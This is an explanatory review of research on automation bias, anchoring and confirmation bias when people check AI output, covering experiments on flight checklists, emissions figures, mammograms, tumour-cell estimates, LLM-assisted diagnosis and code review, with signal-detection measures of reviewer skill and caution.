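# Debiasing human review of AI output: single methods and their combination

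## What does reviewing AI output involve, and which biases distort it?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. The output may be a suspected tumour marked on a scan, a summary written by a large language model (LLM), or a proposed change to a computer program. Organisations add this step because AI systems make mistakes and someone must be accountable for the result. But reviewers tend to accept faulty output that they would have caught working alone, and they sometimes reject correct output. Many of these mistakes lean in a predictable direction, which psychologists call bias. Debiasing means changing the reviewer's instructions, screen or procedure to try to reduce these mistakes.

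### The reviewer's task

A reviewer can accept an AI output, flag it as suspect, correct it, or escalate it to someone with more authority or time. Accepting usually takes a click, while the other three take work and sometimes an argument with a colleague, so the task favors acceptance even before any bias affects the reviewer.

The reviewer also knows less than an author would. A person who writes a summary of a sixty-page file has read the file, but a reviewer may have read only the summary. To discover that a figure in the summary is wrong, the reviewer has to check the file, and often nothing requires them to.

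Experiments mostly study a simpler task than reviewing LLM output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, surveyed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that the usual measures assume a fixed right answer and a person who either accepts or rejects the advice. These assumptions fit LLM output badly, because a draft may contain nine sound paragraphs and one invented date, and the sensible response is to keep most of it. Counting a reviewer's mistakes on such material therefore requires a definition of a wrong output. A workable rule is that an output is wrong if it should not have been approved unchanged.

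### Three biases in one insurance file

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by approving a faulty output, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds the condition that the person must have had access to evidence against the system. Under this condition, a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction.

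Anchoring and confirmation bias affect people's judgement even when no AI is involved. Anchoring is the tendency for a first value or answer to influence a later judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give that evidence more weight.

In an invented case, a claims handler at an insurance company reviews an LLM's summary of a water-damage claim. The summary gives the repair cost as €8,400 and recommends payment, but the builder's invoice in the file is for €4,800. The summary also omits a plumber's note in the file about a slow leak, which the policy does not cover.

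A handler who approves €8,400 because the system recommended it, even though the invoice is one click away, shows automation bias and makes a commission error. A handler who never learns about the slow leak because the summary did not mention it makes an omission error. Anchoring can distort an estimate even when the handler distrusts the summary. Asked for an independent estimate, the handler says €7,000, while a colleague who had seen only the photographs would have said €5,000. Confirmation bias starts from the handler's own opinion. A handler who already thinks the claimant is honest will study the photographs of the wet floor and skim the plumber's note. They might also reject a correct summary that recommended refusing the claim.

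One way to tell the biases apart is by what would prevent the mistake. Automation bias should weaken if the handler believes that a junior colleague wrote the summary. Anchoring should weaken if the handler makes an estimate before seeing any figure, whoever the figure comes from. Confirmation bias depends on the handler's prior opinion of the claimant.

In practice, the three biases overlap. After seeing the €8,400, the handler expects a similar amount, looks for documents that fit it, finds an old quotation for €8,100, stops looking and approves. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and repeatedly found this kind of overlap. People who see the AI's recommendation first can start looking for evidence that supports it, while people who judge before seeing the AI's answer can anchor on their own.

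Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of an algorithm's scores. Participants followed a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name was Dutch. They relied on the algorithm more when its score fit a stereotype, which is confirmation bias. In studies of police officers (Selten and colleagues, 2023) and mental health diagnoses (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), people also accepted advice that matched their own view and doubted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti respond that confirmation bias cannot explain why people in other experiments follow wrong advice despite rating it poorly. That seems right, but the three studies still show that a person's approval of a wrong output is not enough to identify the bias behind it.

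### The engine-fire study

The early research on automation bias comes from aviation. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave flight crews in a simulator a problem that involved shutting down an engine. They compared two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one, and working from a checklist with working from memory.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, when an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

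The 75% and 25% may count crews rather than individual pilots, because the abstract by Mosier and colleagues refers to crews and gives no percentages. It is also unclear how obvious the right answer was. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, uses a scenario modelled on this one and describes it as a decision about which of two engines was more damaged. That is harder than telling a burning engine from a sound one, which would help to explain why a quarter went wrong with paper.

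The conclusion in the 1992 abstract is also broader than the percentages suggest. The researchers warn against anything that makes a checklist procedure more automatic, including asking crews to work from memory, because they argue that crews then gather less information about the actual state of the aircraft. So part of the danger may have little to do with computers.

Skitka tested the computer's role directly by having eighty students do a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid gave no alert for six events, so both groups had to notice those unprompted. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

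The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though Skitka had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the group without it. A good but imperfect aid can raise total performance and still cause errors that people would hardly ever make without it.

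### Too much trust, or too little checking?

Researchers explain automation bias in two main ways. The trust explanation is that people overestimate the system's reliability and give its output too much weight. The effort explanation is that people avoid mental work where they can, and a ready-made answer saves them from searching and comparing. The two explanations predict different behaviour once the contrary evidence is in plain view. People who overtrust the system should still discount that evidence, while people who were only saving effort should weigh it fairly because there is no more effort to avoid.

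Skitka ran that test with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined a cockpit in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and chose which engine to shut down. They made 18 such choices, and each time they were told how reliable both sources were. A choice for the computer scored +1 and a choice for the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. Students went with whichever source was more reliable. A version about a car with an engine warning gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they fail to check, not because they check and then dismiss what they find.

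This is good evidence, but it does not rule out overtrust as an explanation. Overtrust is a mistaken belief about how reliable a system is, and the scenarios removed that mistake by giving every student the correct figure. The average also hid a split between students who consistently leaned towards the computer and those who consistently leaned towards the gauges.

A finding from the flying task is stronger evidence against trust as the explanation, at least in its simple form. Students guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, yet they still followed it in most of the cases where it was wrong. Professionals can behave similarly. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. They also cite Kupfer and colleagues (2023), who found that people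 choosing job candidates with an AI dashboard made more accurate decisions when they checked its recommendations more thoroughly.

By contrast, Küper and colleagues (2025) found that trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how far dermatologists relied on an AI system, according to Romeo and Conti. In Skitka's flying task, the students who believed the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that in the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system followed its threat classification although they had noticed that some displays were wrong. The system fired on a British and an American aircraft, and three aircrew died.

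Differences in how hard the evidence is to reach may best reconcile these findings. Jovchevski and colleagues cite two sets of results from Skitka's group. When all the relevant data were easy to see, a belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance with its wrong recommendations. When the data took more work to find, attention and effort mattered much more than belief. Jovchevski and colleagues use the same distinction to separate "weak" automation bias, where people never look at the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, where they know about it but follow the system anyway.

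If that is right, someone reviewing an LLM's summary of a long file is mostly exposed to the effort problem, because the evidence is hard to find. Someone looking at a scan with the software's verdict printed beside it is more exposed to the trust problem. The two problems also reinforce each other, since a person who trusts a system has less reason to check it. Romeo and Conti accordingly identify trust and task complexity together as the main drivers.

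Asking reviewers which of the two happened will not settle it. In a later cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had never been there. So a reviewer may sincerely report having checked the source without having done so.

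### Why the acceptance rate is not enough

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell right output from wrong and acts on the difference. A person who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right does not meet this standard, even though the system's accuracy gives them good results.

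The acceptance rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it is almost useless on its own. Suppose 40 of 200 outputs are wrong and two reviewers each accept 160. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, even if one rejects exactly the 40 wrong outputs and the other rejects 40 right ones and accepts every error. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of measuring how often people agree with the AI or how often they switch to its answer after seeing it, because neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Each appears in eight of their 22 experiments.

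Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a better measure but can also mislead. If 40 of 200 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts all 200 without reading them is 80% accurate. Sixteen of the 22 experiments used accuracy.

A newer approach, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only cases where the person and the AI disagree. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then decides. One measure records how often the person changes to the correct answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Another records how often the person keeps their correct answer when the AI was wrong. This separates real judgement from lucky agreement, but it requires a first answer from the person, which a reviewer who receives a finished draft never gives. For most review work it is more practical to count separately how many wrong outputs the reviewer flags and how many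 right ones they flag.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory turns those two counts into a measure of skill and a measure of caution. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, that wrong outputs arouse more on average, and that the reviewer flags any output that arouses enough. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures skill as the gap between the average suspicion aroused by wrong outputs and by right ones. The response threshold, written c, measures caution as the amount of suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging an output.

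The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

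Suppose a reviewer checks the same 200 outputs, 40 of which are wrong, and flags 24 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. A manager then warns the reviewer that the system has been making mistakes. On a comparable batch after the warning, the reviewer flags 32 wrong outputs and 40 right ones.

| | Wrong outputs flagged (of 40) | Right outputs flagged (of 160) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
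|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After the warning | 32 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

The warning reduces the number of missed errors from 16 to 8, but accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, which is worse than accepting everything unread. The reviewer objects more readily but is no better at telling wrong from right, so d′ has not improved. Counting only the errors caught would make the warning look like a success.

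The warning can still be worth using. The reviewer catches 8 more errors but raises 24 more false alarms, which is a net benefit if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless flag. A missed error in a drug dose probably does that much harm, but a missed clumsy sentence probably doesn't. An organisation could have got the same result by telling the reviewer to flag more. The reviewer's skill would have improved if they had caught 32 errors and still raised only 16 false alarms, which would have increased d′ to about 2.12.

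The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so analysts adjust such rates slightly. Small samples are the more common problem. With 40 wrong outputs, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.25, so a test of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

The two numbers can also help distinguish too much trust from too little effort. A reviewer who checks the evidence but trusts the system too much needs stronger suspicion before objecting, which should appear mainly as a higher c. A reviewer who never opens the source file has less evidence to judge from, which should appear as a lower d′. A warning that only makes reviewers distrust the system would therefore lower c without changing d′. To raise d′, the warning would have to get them to open the file.

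## How far do wrong AI suggestions mislead reviewers?

Researchers measure how far wrong suggestions mislead reviewers by planting known errors among an AI's suggestions and counting how many the reviewers accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, the largest recent experiment of this kind, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) gave 2,784 people a task close to ordinary office work, which was to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports.

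### Checking figures in emissions reports

Each screen showed a table and one suggested figure for a given year and category of emissions, and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without AI, and copied the kinds of error that LLMs had made on such reports. Everyone checked the same ten tables. The researchers used the first three to create a good or bad first impression and scored only the other seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

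The article appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, after a preprint by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) with the same sample and main findings. The published abstract adds that the AI's early accuracy made no meaningful difference and drops the preprint's phrase "dangerous overreliance". The percentages below come from the preprint.

The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of the misspelled figures, such as one with two digits confused, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke a reporting rule, although every screen showed the rules at the bottom. One correct figure was accepted by only 21% of participants, because they had to know two different ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see that it was right.

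Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They flagged fewer figures than the other half and accepted more incorrect ones, which both abstracts present as a drawback of the extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, attitudes, time spent and other characteristics.

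So the typing seems mainly to have raised people's threshold for flagging a suggestion as wrong. Because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, accuracy could hold steady only if the false-alarm rate fell by at least a third more than the hit rate did. In a batch where nearly all the output is right, the same change would raise accuracy but let more of the few errors through. Where missing more errors is unacceptable, Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones flagged.

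The participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than their age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. On this test, flagging every figure would score 57% and accepting every figure would score 43%, so part of the sceptics' advantage may come from flagging more readily, which would make them less accurate with an AI that is usually right. The participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI. An organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes will probably get people like these non-respondents.

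Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and hard to win, so one that was larger or easier to win might have worked. Participants may also have been trying already, and extra effort doesn't help someone who lacks the accounting knowledge.

First impressions made no difference either. Participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start treated the next seven much as those who saw three right ones did. However, Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three suggestions may be too few to form a lasting impression.

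The main gap in the design is that nobody did the task without suggestions. When someone missed an error, it is therefore unclear whether the suggestion misled them or the table was too hard for them anyway. Difficulty probably explains much of the low score on the reporting rules.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

Some medical experiments have better comparisons. The best-known figures come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which also used a simulated AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

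Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Each drop is the difference between getting right advice and getting wrong advice, so it includes both the help that radiologists lost and the harm that the wrong suggestion did. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how the same radiologists do without any advice.

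Taib and colleagues (2026) studied omission errors. According to Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had failed to mark when they worked alone, but only 39% with the AI. They missed cancers they could see, apparently because no prompt marked them. The sample of readers was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with cases where the AI was wrong.

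### Separating automation bias from anchoring

A radiologist who adopts a wrong grade suggested by AI may be deferring to the system, or the suggestion may have influenced their own judgement. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure these two biases separately with a numerical task. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system. The system detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the others.

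The researchers counted automation bias at a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one DNA sequencing method. They counted a case if the expert's first estimate was on the right side of the cut-off, but the AI's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. That happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

In another 29 assessments, a correct prediction moved the expert from the wrong side of the cut-off to the right one. The advice therefore did slightly more harm than good at the cut-off, although the difference could be chance. The experts' estimates still improved on average. Without a time limit, they were off by 13.6 percentage points when working alone and 11.7 with the AI. Estimates can improve on average even if the decisions based on them do not, because a small change near the cut-off can matter more to a decision than a large change far from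 it.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues modelled the second estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction:

second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

So an expert who first said 40% and then saw a prediction of 20% would end up at around 30%. This is not automatically a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite an argument that moving halfway towards advice is rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and a finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The better evidence of bias is that poor predictions also shifted the experts' estimates, though less than good ones did.

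The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 cases may not be due to its advice. Someone who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice. The two measures also overlap. An estimate that moves from 30% towards a prediction of 10% can cross the cut-off and count as both automation bias and anchoring, so although the experiment gives separate numbers for the two biases, it can't show that they have separate causes.

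### Physicians with faulty LLM advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026.

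Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The group with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with faulty advice and 90.5% without it.

These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. As in the mammography study, the comparison is with reviewers who got good advice. The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done without an LLM, so part of the gap may again come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled.

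Research on other kinds of AI advice has included an unaided baseline. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI advice.

### When reviewers reject good advice

People also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians worked through complex cases using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

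The physicians had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did, but they gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance. The physicians also had to write their own questions to the model, so some may never have seen its best answer.

The pathologists in Rosbach's study were also cautious. They switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in only 67 of 560 assessments, and Rosbach and colleagues describe them as reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the predictions were right. The same group therefore showed both overreliance and underreliance.

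### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience only partly protects reviewers. In the mammography study, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, compared with right ones, by about 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones. These figures are imprecise because the study split just 27 people into three groups. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues sorted people into four bands of experience and measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the expert ignores the AI, to 1, where the expert adopts its prediction. Reliance also fell with experience, by 0.06 per band, or 0.18 between the least and most experienced.

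Beginners also have more to gain when the AI is right. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students benefited most when their own accuracy was lowest, but did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful. An organisation that reserves AI assistance for its senior staff avoids some errors but gives up the largest improvements.

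The pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when they could see its prediction relied on it more. The AI also raised average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. When a reviewer feels sure after reading the AI's answer, that confidence may therefore come from the AI.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, but 19 right answers turned wrong both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread in both, chance could easily produce that difference. Earlier experiments on other tasks disagree about whether hurried people rely on automation more or less. A countdown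 also poorly reproduces the pressure of a long list of waiting patients.

The difficulty of checking probably matters more than any of these. In the emissions task, people caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers but missed most errors that required applying a rule. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped doctors more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, though it fits the effort explanation of automation bias.

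Attitude to AI helps to explain who misses errors, but people also follow wrong advice from humans. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and found that it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did find a difference in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score that was labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

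The teachers could revise the score, and the researchers measured how unfair the mark still was afterwards. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the original score was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% greater under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If the teachers simply trusted AI more than people, they should have corrected lenient scores less under the AI label too. Their deference seems to depend on whether the error hurts or helps the student, which a general measure of trust in AI would not predict.

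### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The experiments measured different things, so a single average for how often reviewers accept AI errors would have no clear meaning.

| Experiment | Wrong suggestions | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | 4 of 7 | No comparison without AI | 31% to 82% of errors caught, by type |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 40 | Correct suggestions | 20% to 46% graded correctly, against 80% to 82% |
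| Taib and colleagues, cancers the AI missed | Deliberately frequent | The same readers without AI | 39% of these cancers found, against 71% |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | The same experts' earlier estimates | 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues, written cases | 3 of 6 | Unaltered advice | Score of 73%, against 85% |

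The 7% looks much smaller than the other effects partly because of its denominator. Rosbach and colleagues divided the 38 cases by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first estimate was wrong. If, for example, 150 assessments had combined a correct first estimate with a wrong AI prediction, the rate among those would be 25%.

The stakes also differ. A participant in the emissions task could lose a £0.75 bonus, and the readings in the mammography study had no consequences. A radiologist at work has to consider the patient and possibly a lawsuit, but also has other cases waiting.

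The share of wrong suggestions ranged from 30% to 57% in the experiments that fixed it. Sánchez notes that the 30% in the mammography study is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Researchers have a practical reason to set the share high, because if only 2% of suggestions were wrong, a radiologist would have to grade 600 mammograms to meet 12 errors. But a laboratory figure may overstate how many errors get past reviewers in practice and understate the percentage of errors they miss. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of wrong outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, they approve 120 errors if 30% of the outputs are wrong, and only 8 if 2% are. Reviewers who rarely meet an error may also stop looking for them, and if they then accept 80% of wrong outputs, the 8 becomes 16. Skitka's flying task, where wrong instructions were rare but usually followed, fits this pattern.

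Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. This is good evidence that the effect is real in several medical fields, but a hospital could not use the 26% figure to predict how many errors its own staff will miss.

AI support can help reviewers overall in real use. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The trial measured the combined effect of good and bad advice, so radiologists may still have sometimes made mistakes by following the AI. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes an older study of automated heart-trace readings that comes closer to measuring how often this happens in ordinary care. Clinicians accepted a false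 reading of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

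## What happens when the output is code?

Programmers reviewed each other's work long before LLMs existed. In most teams, a developer who wants to change the shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on and approve before anyone merges it. The reviewer sees a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. LLMs now write many of these changes, and some also write review comments on them. Code reviewers can make the same mistakes as radiologists or people checking emissions figures, but code differs from a scan or a summary in ways that affect which errors reviewers miss.

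### Tests, hidden faults and self-review

A reviewer can run code, and most projects have automated tests, which are small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the results. A failed test gives the reviewer evidence that the code is wrong without their having to search for it, so it should protect against automation bias better than a source file the reviewer never opens.

But tests cover only part of what reviewers look for. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues that reviewers raised concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, such as duplicated code and documentation that doesn't match the program. The other 23% concerned what the program does, which tests can check, but only for cases somebody thought of. If the same LLM wrote the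 code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the task.

Some developers see this risk. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports one developer's view that tests and automatic style checks tend to catch human mistakes, while LLM-written code may pass both and still be logically wrong.

A fault may also lie outside the lines that the reviewer sees. Suppose that, in a pull request, an LLM changes a function to return a price in euros instead of cents and updates the function's own tests, which pass. But an invoicing module in another file still divides the result by 100. Nothing in the diff looks wrong, so the reviewer has to search for every place that uses the function. Laboratory experiments mostly avoid this problem. Khojah and colleagues, for example, removed links to other files so that participants could finish in ten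 minutes. Real changes are probably harder to review than the ones in these experiments.

The person who checks the code may also have written the prompt. They know what they wanted, which helps them notice when the code does something different. But they also want to finish the task, and a mistake may come from an assumption in their own prompt. A colleague who reviews the code later is more detached, but may not know what the prompt asked for.

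### Starting from an automated review

Tufano and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers start from comments written by an LLM. Their 29 participants, all but one of them professional developers, produced 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 programs, avoiding obvious ones such as those that made a program crash.

For a third of the reviews, participants started from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, shorten or add to. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this complete review themselves and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but they told participants it was generated automatically.

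| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Participants kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, which helps explain why their final lists were longer. Many of the extra issues were minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other issues 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

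GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. If participants had kept those and found half of the remaining faults, as they did when working alone, they would have found about 71%. With the reviews they found 50%, so they added very little to GPT-4's list. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the search. But GPT-4 may have listed the faults that people find easily and missed the ones they also tend to miss, so that even an unbiased reviewer would add little. Comparing how often people with and without the automated review found the faults GPT-4 missed would help decide between these explanations.

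The places where people commented support the bias explanation. The typical review covered about as many lines in all three conditions, but reviewers who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same lines. On one program, three people working alone raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three people with GPT-4's review raised only three. Adding a second reviewer to catch what the first missed will therefore help less if both start from the same list.

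Even with the complete review, participants reported an average of 5.6 issues of their own. They also saved no time, apparently because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. The automated review seems to have narrowed their search without stopping them from checking, and a narrower search mainly leads to omission errors.

The experiment was small, with 24 reviews in each condition. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted fault, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to about double. The extra minutes could also be due to chance. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably list more of the faults. The complete review shows how that could help, but it doesn't show how well people search for the few faults that a very good tool misses.

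### Reading code with an AI label

Reviewers might relax or become suspicious when they believe an LLM wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so the researchers could vary what reviewers believed about its author without changing the quality of the code.

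Participants looked longer at the labelled code. On a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds. On a more complex 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference for passages that people could read quickly.

The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between one point and the next. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on one measure. The jumps may be the same length whether someone reads a difficult condition once or three times, but most people would call three readings more thorough. A better test would be whether participants found more of the faults planted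 in the files, but the researchers chose not to score this.

Besides identifying the author, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as documentation and read it before the code. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see if they matched. Some of the extra time may therefore come from having a specification to check against, regardless of who wrote the code. The researchers could separate this effect from that of the author's identity by presenting the same text as a colleague's description of the task.

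In the interviews, 20 participants said they had judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 said they had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and focused on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less focused on the logic. A trusting reviewer may therefore spend extra time on LLM-written code and still miss a logical error, because they are checking for readability and consistency.

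One game developer said they assume a person who writes strangely complex code had a reason for the effort, but they notice the strangeness immediately when an AI writes it. If that attitude is common, reviewers may give human authors too much credit. This would fit Gaube and colleagues' finding that physicians followed wrong advice from a supposed human expert about as readily as from an AI.

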